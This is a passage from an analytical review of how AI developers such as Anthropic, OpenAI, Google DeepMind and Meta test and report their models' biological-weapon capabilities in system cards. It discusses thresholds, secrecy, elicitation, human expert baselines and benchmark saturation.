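Noosphere89, a commenter on Stein-Perlman's post, defended high thresholds on different grounds. Existing tests do not require a model to keep track of a long project or keep learning as it works, and the commenter thought this explained much of the gap between test scores and real usefulness. A model might need to do extremely well on a short test before it was any use on a project lasting months. This defence works only if, as the commenter wrote, "current evals are basically worthless as capability markers". But if a test is that uninformative,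 a score below a high threshold cannot show that a model is safe either. "Absurd" seems too strong for the 27-question threshold, given how little outsiders know about the questions, but Anthropic gave no argument that would justify using it to rule out danger.

### The case for keeping tests private

Publishing everything would carry risks. The rubric for the uplift trial lists the steps that a good plan must cover and presumably the mistakes that would ruin it, so an attacker could use it as a checklist for his own plan. The rubrics for the 33 questions pose a similar risk because they describe expert answers about particular steps in making a weapon. Anthropic says it withholds some thresholds and results as sensitive, and shares its complete assessment with the outside partners who red-team and evaluate its models before release.

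Contamination is also expensive, because a developer must pay for new questions, rubrics and human scores if its old questions end up in training data. Anthropic met a related problem in some of the computational biology tasks it built with Faculty.ai. Models could score very highly by searching the literature or recalling what they had learned in training, without doing the analysis the tasks were meant to test.

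Ho and Berg accept that some secrecy is probably justified. They think the right amount depends on whom the tests are for, since the public, the company's decision-makers and governments need different things. But they doubt that the danger of disclosure explains all the gaps. The range of possible scores in the uplift trial would be of no use to an attacker, and neither, it seems, would the meaning of "±" or the definition of raw uplift. They also cite OpenAI's o3 card, which mentions red-teaming on biological risk without specifying whether the red-teamers were experts.

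The harmless part of Anthropic's test suite supports their doubt. SecureBio wrote its "creative biology" questions about engineering harmless organisms, so that a developer could measure unusual biological skill without creating dangerous material. Anthropic still published no example. It may have wanted to keep the questions out of training data, but it could hardly have worried that they would help someone make a weapon.

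Companies also withhold information for commercial reasons. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which describes the protections it applied with Opus 4, is a redacted version of an internal document. Anthropic says it removed proprietary information, preliminary analyses and information that could enable attackers. The report covers safeguards rather than tests, but a reader who finds a gap in a model card also cannot tell which kind of reason explains it.

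Ho and Berg raise the less charitable possibility that developers have an incentive to test weakly or underreport what they find, because a worrying result brings delays and extra safeguards. They would put more trust in outside testers such as the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI, SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. The incentive does not explain why Anthropic chose to apply extra safeguards to Opus 4 although the model had not reached the stated thresholds. It is a fairer concern for Sonnet 4, because the verdict on that model meant Anthropic did not have to apply those safeguards.

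### Partial disclosure

A developer can give readers much of what they need without publishing a whole test. Reed and colleagues recommend releasing a single redacted example, which for the 33 questions might show whether the test requires recall or planning and how detailed an answer has to be. But the company chooses the example, and one question out of 33 may not be typical.

Where even that is too risky, a company can use STREAM's alternative, a published statement from an outside body. Anthropic says it shared its complete assessment with partners, which is a step towards this, but the biology section of the card contains no statement from them on whether the thresholds were sensible. Without revealing anything dangerous, such a statement could confirm that the rubric has a maximum of 100 points, that the reviewer considers 70 the right score at which to start worrying, and that the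 critical failures would be hard for a novice to fix.

Anthropic's arrangement for nuclear risks gives the company less control over testing. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the US Department of Energy, evaluates the models itself and shares only high-level metrics and guidance with the company. This removes the concern that a developer is evaluating its own models, but Anthropic does not publish the results, so the public learns even less about nuclear risks than about biological ones.

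Outside verification was still not routine in 2026. In September of that year, the *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* called it "highly concerning" that Anthropic had not asked third parties to verify its claims about the CB-2 threshold.

### Meta's reporting on Llama 4 and Code World Model

Ho and Berg found that Meta's 2025 Llama 4 card said the company had run chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive evaluations, but gave no details except that they included red-teaming. Stein-Perlman likewise noted that Meta did not share the results. Without a score, threshold or description of the questions, readers could not even raise an objection like the one about 125%.

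Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives much more detail. It covers an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, that Meta built for writing and reasoning about computer code. Meta names its private biology tests, including two of its own, BioKnowledge Proxy and BioProtocol Proxy, and separates tests of general laboratory ability from those more closely related to weapons. The report lists the settings used to run each model and gives average scores with 95% confidence intervals. It explains that the intervals account for both the limited number of questions and the variation between a model's answers.

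Meta ran the same tests on three other open-weight models: Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and its own Llama 4 Maverick. The comparison lets readers interpret a private score without seeing the questions. Ho and Berg had complained that nobody knew how one company's model would do on another's private tests, such as how o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's uplift trial. In Meta's biological tests, the new model consistently scored no higher than the other three, and Meta concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add to the risk.

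Meta may have found this openness easier because the model was fairly small and the results were reassuring. The comparison also supports only a relative claim, since a model that performed no better than the other three would pass even if those three were already dangerous.

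## Prompting, tools and model versions: whether the tests drew out full ability

A model can get very different scores on the same questions depending on how testers run it. They decide how many times it may answer, what software it can use, whether it picks an answer from a list or writes its own, and which version to test. None of the three cards that Reed and colleagues graded fully described these choices, so outsiders have had to estimate their effect from other evidence.

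### The score of 39.4% on Cloning Scenarios

Righetti found a clear gap between o1-preview and human experts on only one of OpenAI's three multiple-choice laboratory tests, Cloning Scenarios. In OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (September 2024), GPT-4o, both versions of o1-mini (with and without safety training) and o1-preview without safety training all scored 39.4% on this test. O1-preview with safety training scored 36.4%. Experts score about 60% and guessing gives about 20%, so o1-preview was roughly halfway between guessing and expert performance.

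Righetti found it odd that four of the five scores were identical, and wondered whether there was a problem with the measurement. He thought the test had 41 questions, but OpenAI used 33. On 33 questions, 13 correct answers is 39.4% and 12 is 36.4%, while no whole number of correct answers out of 41 gives either figure. Each question on such a short test is worth about three percentage points, which makes ties more likely. Five equally able models answering independently would still produce four identical scores less than 1% of the time, but these models were closely related and probably got many of the same questions right, so there is no strong reason to suspect a mistake.

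The score is also imprecise because the test has only 33 questions. If we treat them as a sample of the cloning problems FutureHouse could have written, the 95% interval for o1-preview's 13 correct answers is about 25% to 56%. O1-preview probably did worse than the experts and better than guessing, but either gap could be small or large, and the expert score is also imprecise.

The experts also worked under better conditions. Unlike the model, they had specialised DNA software and could split a problem into smaller ones instead of answering it in one go. However, OpenAI labels the model's scores "Consensus@32", which normally means that the model answers each question 32 times and only its most common answer counts.

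Voting of this kind helps if a model's mistakes are scattered. If a model picks the right answer 45% of the time on every question and spreads its errors evenly over four wrong options, a vote over 32 attempts will nearly always be right. But if the model is always right on 45% of the questions and always wrong on the others, voting leaves its score at 45%.

For hacking tests, OpenAI and government testers often use a more generous rule called "pass@N", which counts a success if any of the model's N attempts works. This is reasonable for hacking, since an attacker usually knows at once when he has broken in. It would be useless for a multiple-choice test, because random guessing among five options would produce the right answer at least once in 32 attempts 99.9% of the time. Readers can't tell from a percentage alone which rule was used.

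### DNA software, web browsing and repeated answers

The US AI Safety Institute tried giving models the missing software, as described in its November 2024 joint report with the UK institute on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). It connected Sonnet, o1-preview and two other models to a programming environment with packages for handling DNA sequences and simulating cloning. Its staff ran trials, read the logs and fixed common errors before the main test. The tools significantly improved the scores of Sonnet and o1-preview on SeqQA, a set of 600 questions about DNA and protein sequences, but had "no clear effect" on Cloning Scenarios.

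This is the best evidence that o1-preview did badly for reasons other than a lack of software, but it is fairly weak because 33 questions are too few to reveal a moderate improvement. For a score near 40%, the standard error is 8 or 9 points on 33 questions and about 2 points on 600. Tools could have raised the cloning score by ten points, and the testers could not have distinguished the gain from chance. The testers had also tuned their setup mainly for the Claude models, which may have put o1-preview at a disadvantage.

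A month later, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported on o1, the successor to o1-preview. They again found that tools made only a marginal difference on the 33 Cloning Scenarios questions when the model answered each question once, and o1 scored below the human experts. When the testers instead took its most frequent answer over 20 tries, o1 with tools matched the experts.

This does not show that o1-preview could have matched the experts in September. O1 was a newer model, and o1-preview's 39.4% already came from a vote over 32 answers, though without tools. Tools and voting may help much only when used together, or o1 may have been a better model. The result doesn't contradict any score in OpenAI's December card for o1, because OpenAI had dropped Cloning Scenarios by then. It does make the earlier gap between model and experts seem less certain, since a user who doesn't know the right answer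 can ask 20 times and take the most common reply.

The effect of web access is harder to judge. OpenAI argues in its *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (April 2025) that browsing can inflate scores, because a model may find the answers to a published test online instead of working them out. On the private Gryphon questions, which avoid this problem, browsing added 7% to the score of the o3 version that OpenAI planned to launch and nothing to o4-mini's score.

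OpenAI's reason for excluding browsing is good if the aim is to measure reasoning. But a novice who wants to make a weapon also has the internet, and a model can help him by finding the right paper. Developers would ideally report results with and without browsing, and block any page that contains the test's answers.

The software that connects a model to its tools can matter as much as the tools. For the September 2024 card, OpenAI tested its models on small online tasks, including ordering synthetic DNA and finding a published genome sequence, with and without a web-browsing system built by Ranger, a software-testing company. On the DNA order, o1-mini had a 100% success rate with Ranger's system and 0% without it. On the genome search, o1-preview had a 0% success rate with the system and 100% without it. OpenAI concluded that models could not yet automate such work, but testing with only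 one of the two setups would have missed something that one of the models could do.

Even the number of attempts in these tasks is unclear. In the December card for o1, OpenAI again describes the results as success rates over ten attempts, but it gives o1 scores of 83% and 17%, neither of which is possible with ten attempts.

### Novices with GPT-4o

A novice using a model can notice its mistakes and ask follow-up questions, which nobody does when the model takes a test alone. This seemed to matter a lot on OpenAI's long-form questions about making a biological threat. Righetti reported that novices with only the internet scored 20% to 30%, while novices who also had GPT-4o scored 50% to 70%. Experts with the internet scored 30% to 50%. A month after publishing its GPT-4o results, OpenAI released the o1-preview card, in which GPT-4o working alone scored close to zero on long-form questions.

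If these figures describe the same test, a model that was useless by itself helped novices outperform experts, and a developer relying on the model's own score would have missed nearly all of the danger. Righetti suggested from this comparison that novices working with o1-preview might beat the experts' 60% on Cloning Scenarios. But he warned that OpenAI might have changed the questions or the scoring in between, since it had scattered the details across several documents.

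The September card contains another reason for doubt. The biologists compared GPT-4o's long-form answers with expert answers, which OpenAI drew at random from the experts' three highest-scoring ones, and judged GPT-4o's more accurate 51.5% of the time. A model that could not answer such questions at all should not have matched good expert answers.

The near-zero score may instead reflect a strict automatic grader, which was itself a version of o1-preview. Refusals could also explain it, because OpenAI marked the two o1 models in that chart as having no safety training but did not mark GPT-4o that way. We can therefore infer little from the score about how much a person adds to a model. The novices' own improvement does not depend on that score and is more relevant to a threshold about help for novices, although it also comes from a written test.

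Testers can measure a person's contribution more directly. In the hacking tests described in US AISI and UK AISI's joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, British staff gave the model hints or corrected it when it got stuck, to find the least human help it needed to complete a task. A similar measure in biology would be more informative than a pass or fail. It would also be expensive, since an expert has to follow every run, and the result would overstate what a novice can do if he wouldn't know which hints to give.

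### Answer formats in the Virology Capabilities Test

Testers' choice of answer format can also hide progress between models. For o3, OpenAI ran the Virology Capabilities Test as a multiple-choice test with one correct answer per question. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, so o3 appeared no better at solving problems in virology experiments. SecureBio recommends a harder format in which the model must identify every correct answer. Reed and colleagues report that in SecureBio's own tests with this format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

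In the easier format, a model can find the answer by ruling out the alternatives, and once it has, further knowledge about the other options doesn't raise its score. The harder format rewards that extra knowledge. Suppose a question has five statements and a model must judge all of them correctly. If it judges each statement correctly 81% of the time, independently of the others, it will get the whole question right about 35% of the time (0.81 to the fifth power). At 85% per statement, its score rises to 44%. The per-statement rates are invented to match the two scores, but they show how a strict format can make a small improvement obvious.

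Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may be saturated, meaning that it no longer separates strong models. This is plausible, but 59% would be a strangely low score for a saturated test, because it implies that neither model could answer the remaining questions even when it only had to pick one option. Chance may also have hidden an improvement of several points in o3, because with 350 questions each score has a standard error of about 2.6 points. The question sets also differed slightly, because OpenAI used an early version of the test. OpenAI couldn't have followed SecureBio's published recommendation, which appeared after the o3 card.

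Both models scored higher on the easier format, so it doesn't make a dangerous model look safe in absolute terms. But it may not detect a difference between models, which is a problem if a developer argues that a new model is no more dangerous than the last one.

A harder format can also understate what a model knows. For the December report on o1, US AISI rewrote five groups of SeqQA questions so that models had to produce answers instead of choosing them. US AISI and UK AISI found that scores generally fell, which suggests that the multiple-choice options had been helping. But many of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 where the answer key had 379. An automatic grader gives such answers no credit, though they might be close enough for lab work.

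### Near-final and released versions of o1-preview and o1

Most of the scores in the o1-preview card came from a "near-final" model that OpenAI was still training. OpenAI disclosed this and called the released model's further improvements "slight", but some of the improvements it reported were large.

| Test | Near-final o1-preview | Final o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges, high-school level | 26.7% | 43.0% |
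| Hacking challenges, professional level | 2.5% | 7.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 28.4% | 41.4% |

In biology, OpenAI gave a final score only for ProtocolQA, on which the released model did about eight points better. It gave none for Cloning Scenarios or the Gryphon questions, so readers don't know whether the released model improved on those too. In OpenAI's defence, it also based its rating partly on tests of a version of o1-preview without safety training, which had been about as good as the final model on the hacking challenges. On ProtocolQA, however, the final model beat both that version and the weaker one.

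The same issue caused more dispute when OpenAI released o1 in December 2024. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* (2024), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, charged that the system card published with o1 described a substantially weaker model. He had noticed that o1 often scored worse than o1-preview in the card, although users found o1 clearly better.

An OpenAI employee who posts under the name Roon confirmed much of this. He wrote that OpenAI had run the danger tests on an earlier version that was worse at following instructions, and that the released o1 was better than o1-preview "in every meaningful way". He said the tests were meant to certify that models are not dangerous, not to show off what they can do. Zvi thought this made things worse, because OpenAI could hardly certify a model it hadn't tested. He wrote to OpenAI on 11 December and had received no substantive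 reply when he published two days later.

In the version of the o1 system card dated 5 December, OpenAI states that the model in its danger tests was "a near-final, post-mitigation model" and that the numbers for the released model might vary, so Zvi went too far when he suggested that the card had not mentioned the problem. But OpenAI's statement did not make clear that the tested model was noticeably worse. It solved 13% of the college-level hacking challenges, compared with 25% for o1-preview, and OpenAI attributed most of the difference to o1-preview following instructions better. US AISI and UK AISI also had trouble with the early version of o1 they received, which often called tools incorrectly or got the output format wrong.

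The effect on the biology results was probably smaller. Most of those tests consist of questions with graded answers, so they depend less on tools and exact formatting than a hacking task with dozens of steps. On BioLP-bench, a short-answer test of finding faults in laboratory procedures, the two o1 versions scored 33% to 34% and o1-preview 36%, a difference that could easily be chance. Zvi would have been surprised if the released o1 deserved a "high" rating, but he worried that the same combination of mistakes could one day cause OpenAI to rate a model as "medium" when it was really "high".

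OpenAI (2025) was much clearer the next month in its card for o3-mini. It named the two versions it had tested and said the launched one had small improvements from further training. It had used the near-final version only for red-teaming and two persuasion tests, and the launched version for everything else, including the biology tests. OpenAI also argued that the near-final results remained valid for the launched model, and readers who disagreed could tell which results were affected.

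### O3-pro and GPT-5's pro mode

OpenAI also sells "pro" versions of some models, which use more computing power for each answer. Zvi complained that the December 2024 card did not cover o1 pro either. In June 2025, OpenAI released o3-pro without a card or biology results of its own. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, objected that a system card is supposed to cover the whole system, not just the model inside it. He wrote that OpenAI should say so if it had decided that a full assessment wasn't worth the time.

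OpenAI handled GPT-5's pro mode differently two months later. It ran the biology tests on the pro mode because, according to the GPT-5 card, extra parallel computing can raise scores on some tests and the model was near the High threshold for biology. It did not repeat its general safety tests, because it considered the ordinary reasoning model's results strong proxies.

Both reasons seem to apply to o3-pro. In April, OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. A few extra points could matter for a model that close to the threshold. The American institute's result on Cloning Scenarios also shows that extra computing can matter in biology, because o1 matched experts with 20 answers but not with one.

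OpenAI may have tested o3-pro without publishing the results, or may have had internal evidence that the additional computing made little difference. Outsiders cannot check. A single paragraph explaining why o3's results were enough to assess o3-pro would have answered Brundage.

### The general charge of under-elicitation

Stein-Perlman claimed more broadly in his 2025 post that AI companies generally fail to draw out their models' full abilities in dangerous-capability tests, and so underestimate them. His measured examples come from AI research tasks, so they may not generalize to biology.

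AI research and hacking tasks usually require a model to work through many steps with software tools. Small failures accumulate over these steps, so changes in setup can have large effects. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task only 36% of the time. If better software around the model raises that rate to 99% per step, the model completes the task 82% of the time. METR estimated that about 70% of o1's failures on its tasks were probably spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly. Righetti cited a Google security team that used an elaborate set of tools to raise GPT-4 Turbo's score on a hacking benchmark from roughly 5–25% to 75–100%, months after the model's release.

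In biology, the measured effects are smaller and less consistent. DNA software helped on SeqQA but not clearly on Cloning Scenarios, and browsing helped o3 but not o4-mini. Taking the most common of 20 answers raised o1 to expert level on one short test. No biological result is comparable to the one from Google, but few people outside the companies have looked for one, and the American institute described its own tools as fairly basic.

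OpenAI also makes some effort to draw out its models' abilities. It tests versions it has trained not to refuse, which removes the most obvious reason for a low score on questions about weapons. It says it tries custom training, different prompts and supporting software "where relevant", but it rarely specifies which it used for which test.

The thresholds concern novices, who would not build an elaborate testing setup, so lighter elicitation is somewhat defensible as a measure of what they could do in the first weeks after a release. It becomes less defensible as skilled users share their methods, because a novice can later download a tool that he could never have written. US AISI and UK AISI expected users to find ways of improving a model's performance that the institutes had missed in their limited time with it. METR had even less time with o1-preview. It received the model on 3 September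 2024 and stopped testing on 9 September, three days before the release, and said that it could not confidently put an upper limit on what the model could do.

The companies do not really deny that their tests understate what models can do. OpenAI wrote in the December 2024 card that more elicitation "could" bring out behaviour beyond what it had seen, and in the o3-mini card that this was "likely". The disagreement is about how much ability the tests miss and whether it would change a verdict. Zvi pointed out that a claim of safety needs an upper bound on ability, while the tests give only a lower bound. If a model scores 40% and the danger starts at 60%, the developer has to show that better prompts and tools would not add 20 points.

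A developer can account for this by estimating how much a model might improve and including that estimate in its verdict. Righetti cited Anthropic, which found that Claude 3 had triggered none of its hard CBRN tests but estimated a 30% chance that it would trigger at least one within three months. OpenAI published no such estimate for o1-preview. The problem persisted in 2026, when reviewers questioned the token budget, the limit on how much text a model can process or produce, in Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.1.

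## Missing comparisons with human experts

Without scores from people on the same questions, readers can't tell whether a model has clearly failed a test. Several of the cards behind the 2024 and 2025 verdicts included no such scores, even where others had already published them.

Reed and colleagues describe expert performance as a natural threshold for ruling out risk, so that a score below it counts as some evidence of safety. This is generous to developers, because developers' thresholds concern help for novices, and a model could do worse than a virologist and still be far more useful to a beginner than a search engine. But a model that does as well as experts has clearly not failed the test, so a verdict that it falls below a developer's threshold needs other evidence.

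### O1-preview and the experts on ProtocolQA

In its September 2024 system card, OpenAI reported that o1-preview scored 74.5% on ProtocolQA before safety training and 73.1% in a near-final version with that training. The final model scored 81%. OpenAI gave no human score, but FutureHouse had reported that experts with internet access scored about 79%. Righetti compared the two figures and concluded that o1-preview did about as well as experts using Google.

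The test has too few questions to distinguish the scores. OpenAI used 108 questions, so the standard error of the final score of 81% is √(0.81 × 0.19 / 108), or about 3.8 percentage points. The 95% interval extends about 7.4 points on either side of the score.

| | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.4% | 48% to 67% |
| O1-preview, near-final | 73.1% | 65% to 81% |
| O1-preview, final | 81% | 74% to 88% |
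| Experts with internet access | about 79% | |

Only GPT-4o clearly did worse than the experts. ProtocolQA was therefore some evidence that GPT-4o lacked expert troubleshooting skills, but not that o1-preview did. We don't know the expert score exactly, and even if we did, telling 81% from 79% would take about 1,500 questions.

The experts and o1-preview also worked under different conditions. The experts could search the internet, which may have given them an advantage, as it is unclear whether o1-preview could. However, the model's charted scores came from a vote over 32 attempts at each question, which probably helped it a little.

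OpenAI could reply that it used ProtocolQA only as an early indicator while it developed real laboratory tests, and that a scientist who can spot a mistake on paper may still be clumsy in the lab. This is a fair point about the test, but it means that ProtocolQA does not support OpenAI's claim that the model could not replace hands-on skills.

Elsewhere in the same card, OpenAI did compare the model with people. Biologists judged pairs of written answers, one from an expert and one from o1-preview without safety training. They preferred the model's answers for accuracy 72% of the time and judged its procedures easier to carry out in a laboratory 74% of the time. OpenAI did not include such comparisons in the multiple-choice tests that were supposed to show the limits of the model's help.

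### Expert scores on the Gryphon questions

OpenAI said it used the private Gryphon questions on tacit knowledge to find out whether models could "answer as well as experts", but it published no expert score. GPT-4o and the near-final o1-preview both scored 66.7%, and o1-preview without safety training scored 69.1%. OpenAI described the gain over GPT-4o as non-trivial, though it was only 2.4 points.

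A score of 69% might have been as good as an expert's if the answer key contained mistakes. Righetti pointed out that such mistakes are common in difficult multiple-choice tests. In GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, only 74% had uncontroversially correct answers. In MMLU, another widely used test, only 43% of the virology questions were free of errors.

Mistakes in a test's answer key can lower even an expert's score. If 74% of the Gryphon questions had a sound key, as in GPQA, and an expert matched the key on the rest only by luck, one time in four, an expert who knew every answer would score 0.74 + 0.26 × 0.25, or about 80%. Under the same assumptions, an expert who knew 85% of the answers would score 0.74 × 0.85 + 0.26 × 0.25, or about 69%, the same as o1-preview. We don't know whether the Gryphon key was this bad or whether the questions had four options. But without an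 expert score, a reader cannot tell a weak model from a strong one on a flawed test. A human baseline largely solves this problem, because the experts lose marks to the same mistakes.

OpenAI supplied the missing figures in December in the system card for o1, reporting scores of 57% for the median expert and 80% for the "consensus" of experts. Every model beat the median, but none beat the consensus. If the questions and scoring had not changed since September, o1-preview had already outscored the median expert when OpenAI concluded that the model could not help novices enough to be rated "high".

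GPT-4o, which OpenAI had rated "low" for these weapons, also scored above the median expert. Few people thought GPT-4o was dangerous, so this weakens any argument that such a score means a model is dangerous. It also means the Gryphon questions could not have reassured anyone about either model.

An average may also hide differences between topics. Righetti noted that an average of 66% could come from scores near 90% on questions about one threat and near 40% on questions about another. Someone who wanted to make a weapon would need help with only one of those threats. An overall expert score doesn't show these differences, so a developer would have to break down both the human and the model results by topic.

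### Gemini 2.5 Pro with expert scores added

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Its June 2025 model card charted results on six multiple-choice tests: an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), the ProtocolQA, Cloning Scenarios and SeqQA parts of LAB-Bench, and the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP. The new model did somewhat better than its predecessors on each, but readers could not tell from this comparison how good it was.

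Reed and colleagues redrew the chart with expert scores from three published papers. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and was "plausibly within the margin of error" on the other three.

Under the chart, they acknowledge a flaw in their comparison. The virologists took VCT in the harder format, which required finding every correct answer, while Gemini only had to pick one. The virologists would presumably have scored higher in the easier format, as o3 did. VCT seems likely to be one of Gemini's three wins. If so, the fair count is two wins, three results too close to call and one unknown.

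A model could also score well below the experts and still be "within the margin of error". OpenAI used only 33 Cloning Scenarios questions, and on a test that short, a score near 60% has a margin of error of about 17 points either way. The overlay is therefore good evidence that the six tests could not rule out expert-level knowledge, but weaker evidence that the model had it.

Google's choice to compare the new model with earlier Gemini models has some merit. If those models were already available and had done no harm, a reader may mainly want to know how much the new one adds. McCaslin and colleagues allow a developer to use scores from earlier models where it has no human baseline, provided it explains why they are a valid guide to the model's abilities or risk. But Google could have included human baselines, because all three papers had appeared by April 2025, two months before the card,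 and it could have copied the scores with a note about the VCT format.

Older models' scores can also change after launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its comparison figures for earlier models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the scores published at launch. A small improvement over a predecessor can therefore mean that the new model is only slightly better, or that the predecessor has improved since its release.

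### The typical expert and the consensus

By the end of 2024, OpenAI had begun to publish expert scores for most of its laboratory tests. It changed ProtocolQA to require models to write their own answers, which it considered harder and more realistic. It also recruited 19 PhD scientists with more than a year of laboratory experience to answer the questions. OpenAI reported the results again in February 2025 in its *Deep research System Card*, which covers a tool that searches the web at length and writes reports.

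| Test | September 2024 | December 2024 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | No expert score (multiple choice) | Consensus 57%, median 42% (written answers) | Consensus 54%, median 42% (written answers) |
| Gryphon questions | No expert score | Consensus 80%, median 57% | Consensus 80%, 80th-percentile PhD 63% |
| BioLP-bench | Not in the card | Average 38.4% | Average 38.4% |

Later accounts often give the expert score on written ProtocolQA as 54%, but that is the consensus score, and a typical expert got 42%. Two months earlier, the consensus score had been 57%. Both cards describe the same 108 questions and a panel of 19 scientists, and neither explains the change. The difference amounts to only three or four questions, so OpenAI may have corrected some grades.

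The cards do not define "consensus" either. It presumably means the answer the experts agreed on as a group, or the one most of them gave. Either would usually be more accurate than a typical expert's answer, because individual mistakes cancel out. A consensus baseline is therefore harder for a model to match, which helps a developer that wants to report that its model fell short.

A vote among experts is in one sense the fair comparison, because OpenAI had also let its models vote over 32 attempts in the September tests. But a user can ask a model the same question 32 times for very little money, while a novice who wants to build a weapon cannot consult 19 scientists. A model as good as one typical PhD would already help such a novice a great deal. The median therefore seems the better figure for a rule-out test, while the consensus is more suitable for a claim that a model has surpassed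 human experts.

The choice made no difference for deep research. The versions with safety training scored 28% and 27% on ProtocolQA, the highest of any model in the card but far below both expert figures. This is the clearest gap between models and experts in OpenAI's early cards, and unlike the September results, it supports a claim that the models lacked something experts had.

The choice of baseline matters more for later models. GPT-5.3 Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026, reportedly scored 43.8%, about ten points below the expert baseline of 54%. If the median expert score is still 42%, the model did slightly better than the typical expert.

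On the Gryphon questions, OpenAI replaced the median with the 80th-percentile PhD, who scored 63%. Most of the models beat this score too. If the panel was the same, o1-preview's September scores would have put it ahead of about four in five experts. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to justify a human score that is neither an average nor the same measure they use for the model. OpenAI did not explain in either card why it chose the consensus or why it switched from the median to the 80th percentile.

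### How reliable the expert scores are

BioLP-bench shows how much a comparison can depend on who the experts were. Like the written version of ProtocolQA, it asks for the fault in a laboratory procedure. In December 2024, o1-preview scored 36% and experts scored 38.4%. Two months later, OpenAI reported that o3-mini and every later model had outperformed the experts. Yet all the models were still well below the typical scientist on ProtocolQA, which OpenAI describes as similar in format. Readers could therefore have drawn opposite conclusions about whether models could troubleshoot laboratory work, depending on which test they looked at.

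The makeup of the panels is one possible explanation. BioLP-bench used graduate students because money was short, while LAB-Bench used PhD-level scientists. BioLP-bench's author has said that the two groups may not be comparable. More experienced people would probably have scored above the students' 38.4%, which would have made o1-preview look less impressive.

More fundamentally, the author worries that the two tests may not measure the same skill. GPT-4o and an older version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had fairly close scores on the original multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA, 53% and 48%, but on BioLP-bench GPT-4o scored 17% and Sonnet only 7.1%.

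A human baseline can help with part of this question. Experts scored about twice as high on the multiple-choice ProtocolQA as on BioLP-bench (79% and 38%), and so did o1-preview (81% and 36%). BioLP-bench might simply be twice as hard. But this does not explain why Sonnet fell so much further behind GPT-4o, and it assumes that the two groups of experts were equally good. BioLP-bench also draws its 800 questions from only 11 procedures, so a model that happens to know one procedure well may gain on dozens of questions.

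The experts' scores also have sampling error. OpenAI did not report how much scores varied among its 19 scientists. If their individual scores typically differed from the average by 12 points (an invented figure), the 95% interval for the median would be about 35% to 49%. Deep research, at 28%, would still be below that interval, but a model at 43.8% could be better or worse than the typical scientist.

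Small errors in the human score matter most when experts do well. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, which found that top models had passed the reported expert scores on several tests, expresses each result as

(model score − expert score) / (1 − expert score)

so that 0 means expert level and 1 means a perfect score. O1-preview's 81% on ProtocolQA comes to about 0.10 if experts score 79%. If the true expert score were 75%, the result would be 0.24, and if it were 83%, the result would be −0.12. A shift of four points in the baseline is enough to move the model from slightly above the experts to below them. The formula also treats 100% as attainable, which it isn't if the answer key has mistakes.

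The expert score on VCT is also hard to interpret. Virologists reportedly averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, which seems very low for people answering questions about their daily work. The strict format could explain much of it. If a question has five independent statements, a virologist who judges each correctly 74% of the time gets all five right only 22% of the time. On the same assumption, o3's 44% corresponds to 85% per statement, only 11 points above the virologists. O3 still did better, but calling it "twice as good as experts" would exaggerate the difference.

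Human scores also depend on the experts' time, tools and effort. FutureHouse thought its experts could have done better on Cloning Scenarios if they had tried harder. OpenAI gave the number and qualifications of its ProtocolQA scientists, but did not say how long they had, whether they could search the internet or what they were paid. It did not even say how many experts set the Gryphon baseline. *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading AI benchmarks, awards 10 points out of 15 for reporting a human score, and the full 15 only if the makers also explain how they obtained it. The Gryphon baseline in OpenAI's cards would earn 10.

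A poor baseline can skew the comparison for or against the developer. Tired or inexperienced participants make a model look more capable than it is, which might lead a cautious company to add unnecessary safeguards. A pooled score from a strong panel makes the same model look weaker. Readers need to know how the developer chose and tested its experts to tell which way the comparison is skewed.

### Control groups in place of a fixed expert score

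A developer can avoid some of these problems by testing people with and without the model on the same task. Anthropic reportedly did this with PhD-level biologists for its 2026 card on Claude Mythos Preview. Those with the model averaged 0.64, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. Both groups had the same task and rubric, so a difference in answer format can't explain the gap, though it might for VCT.

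But such a trial measures how much a model adds to what an expert can already do, while CB-1 and OpenAI's High threshold concern people with basic training. It also costs far more than a benchmark, so a developer is unlikely to repeat it for every release. A published expert score is a much cheaper comparison for the routine tests in between. The developer can usually take it from the benchmark's own paper, as long as people and models answered the questions in the same format.

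## Saturated benchmarks and what a high score shows about real danger

Once models match a human baseline, it can no longer help a developer argue that a model is safe. For their Epoch AI review, Ho and Berg collected scores on eleven public biology tests. In early 2023, models mostly did worse than human experts. By June 2025, they were clearly ahead on most tests and often close to a perfect score.

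This affected much of the published evidence, since benchmarks made up 40% to 80% of the biological tests in the three main companies' cards. Ho and Berg calculated these shares from small counts (4 of 10 for Anthropic, 2 of 4 for OpenAI and 4 of 5 for Google DeepMind), and the results depend on what counts as one test. They treated the four parts of LAB-Bench that Anthropic ran as a single test. Counting them separately raises Anthropic's share to 7 of 13, or 54%.

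Of the eight developers in the survey, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had released no information on whether they had tested their models for biological risk, although xAI had written in a draft policy that it had "examined utilizing" four such tests.

### What saturation does to a rule-out test

A score near 100% on a test about dangerous biology mostly means that the test has stopped being useful, even though the score looks alarming. Once nearly every new model passes, whether or not it is dangerous, developers can learn almost nothing about a model's danger from a pass.

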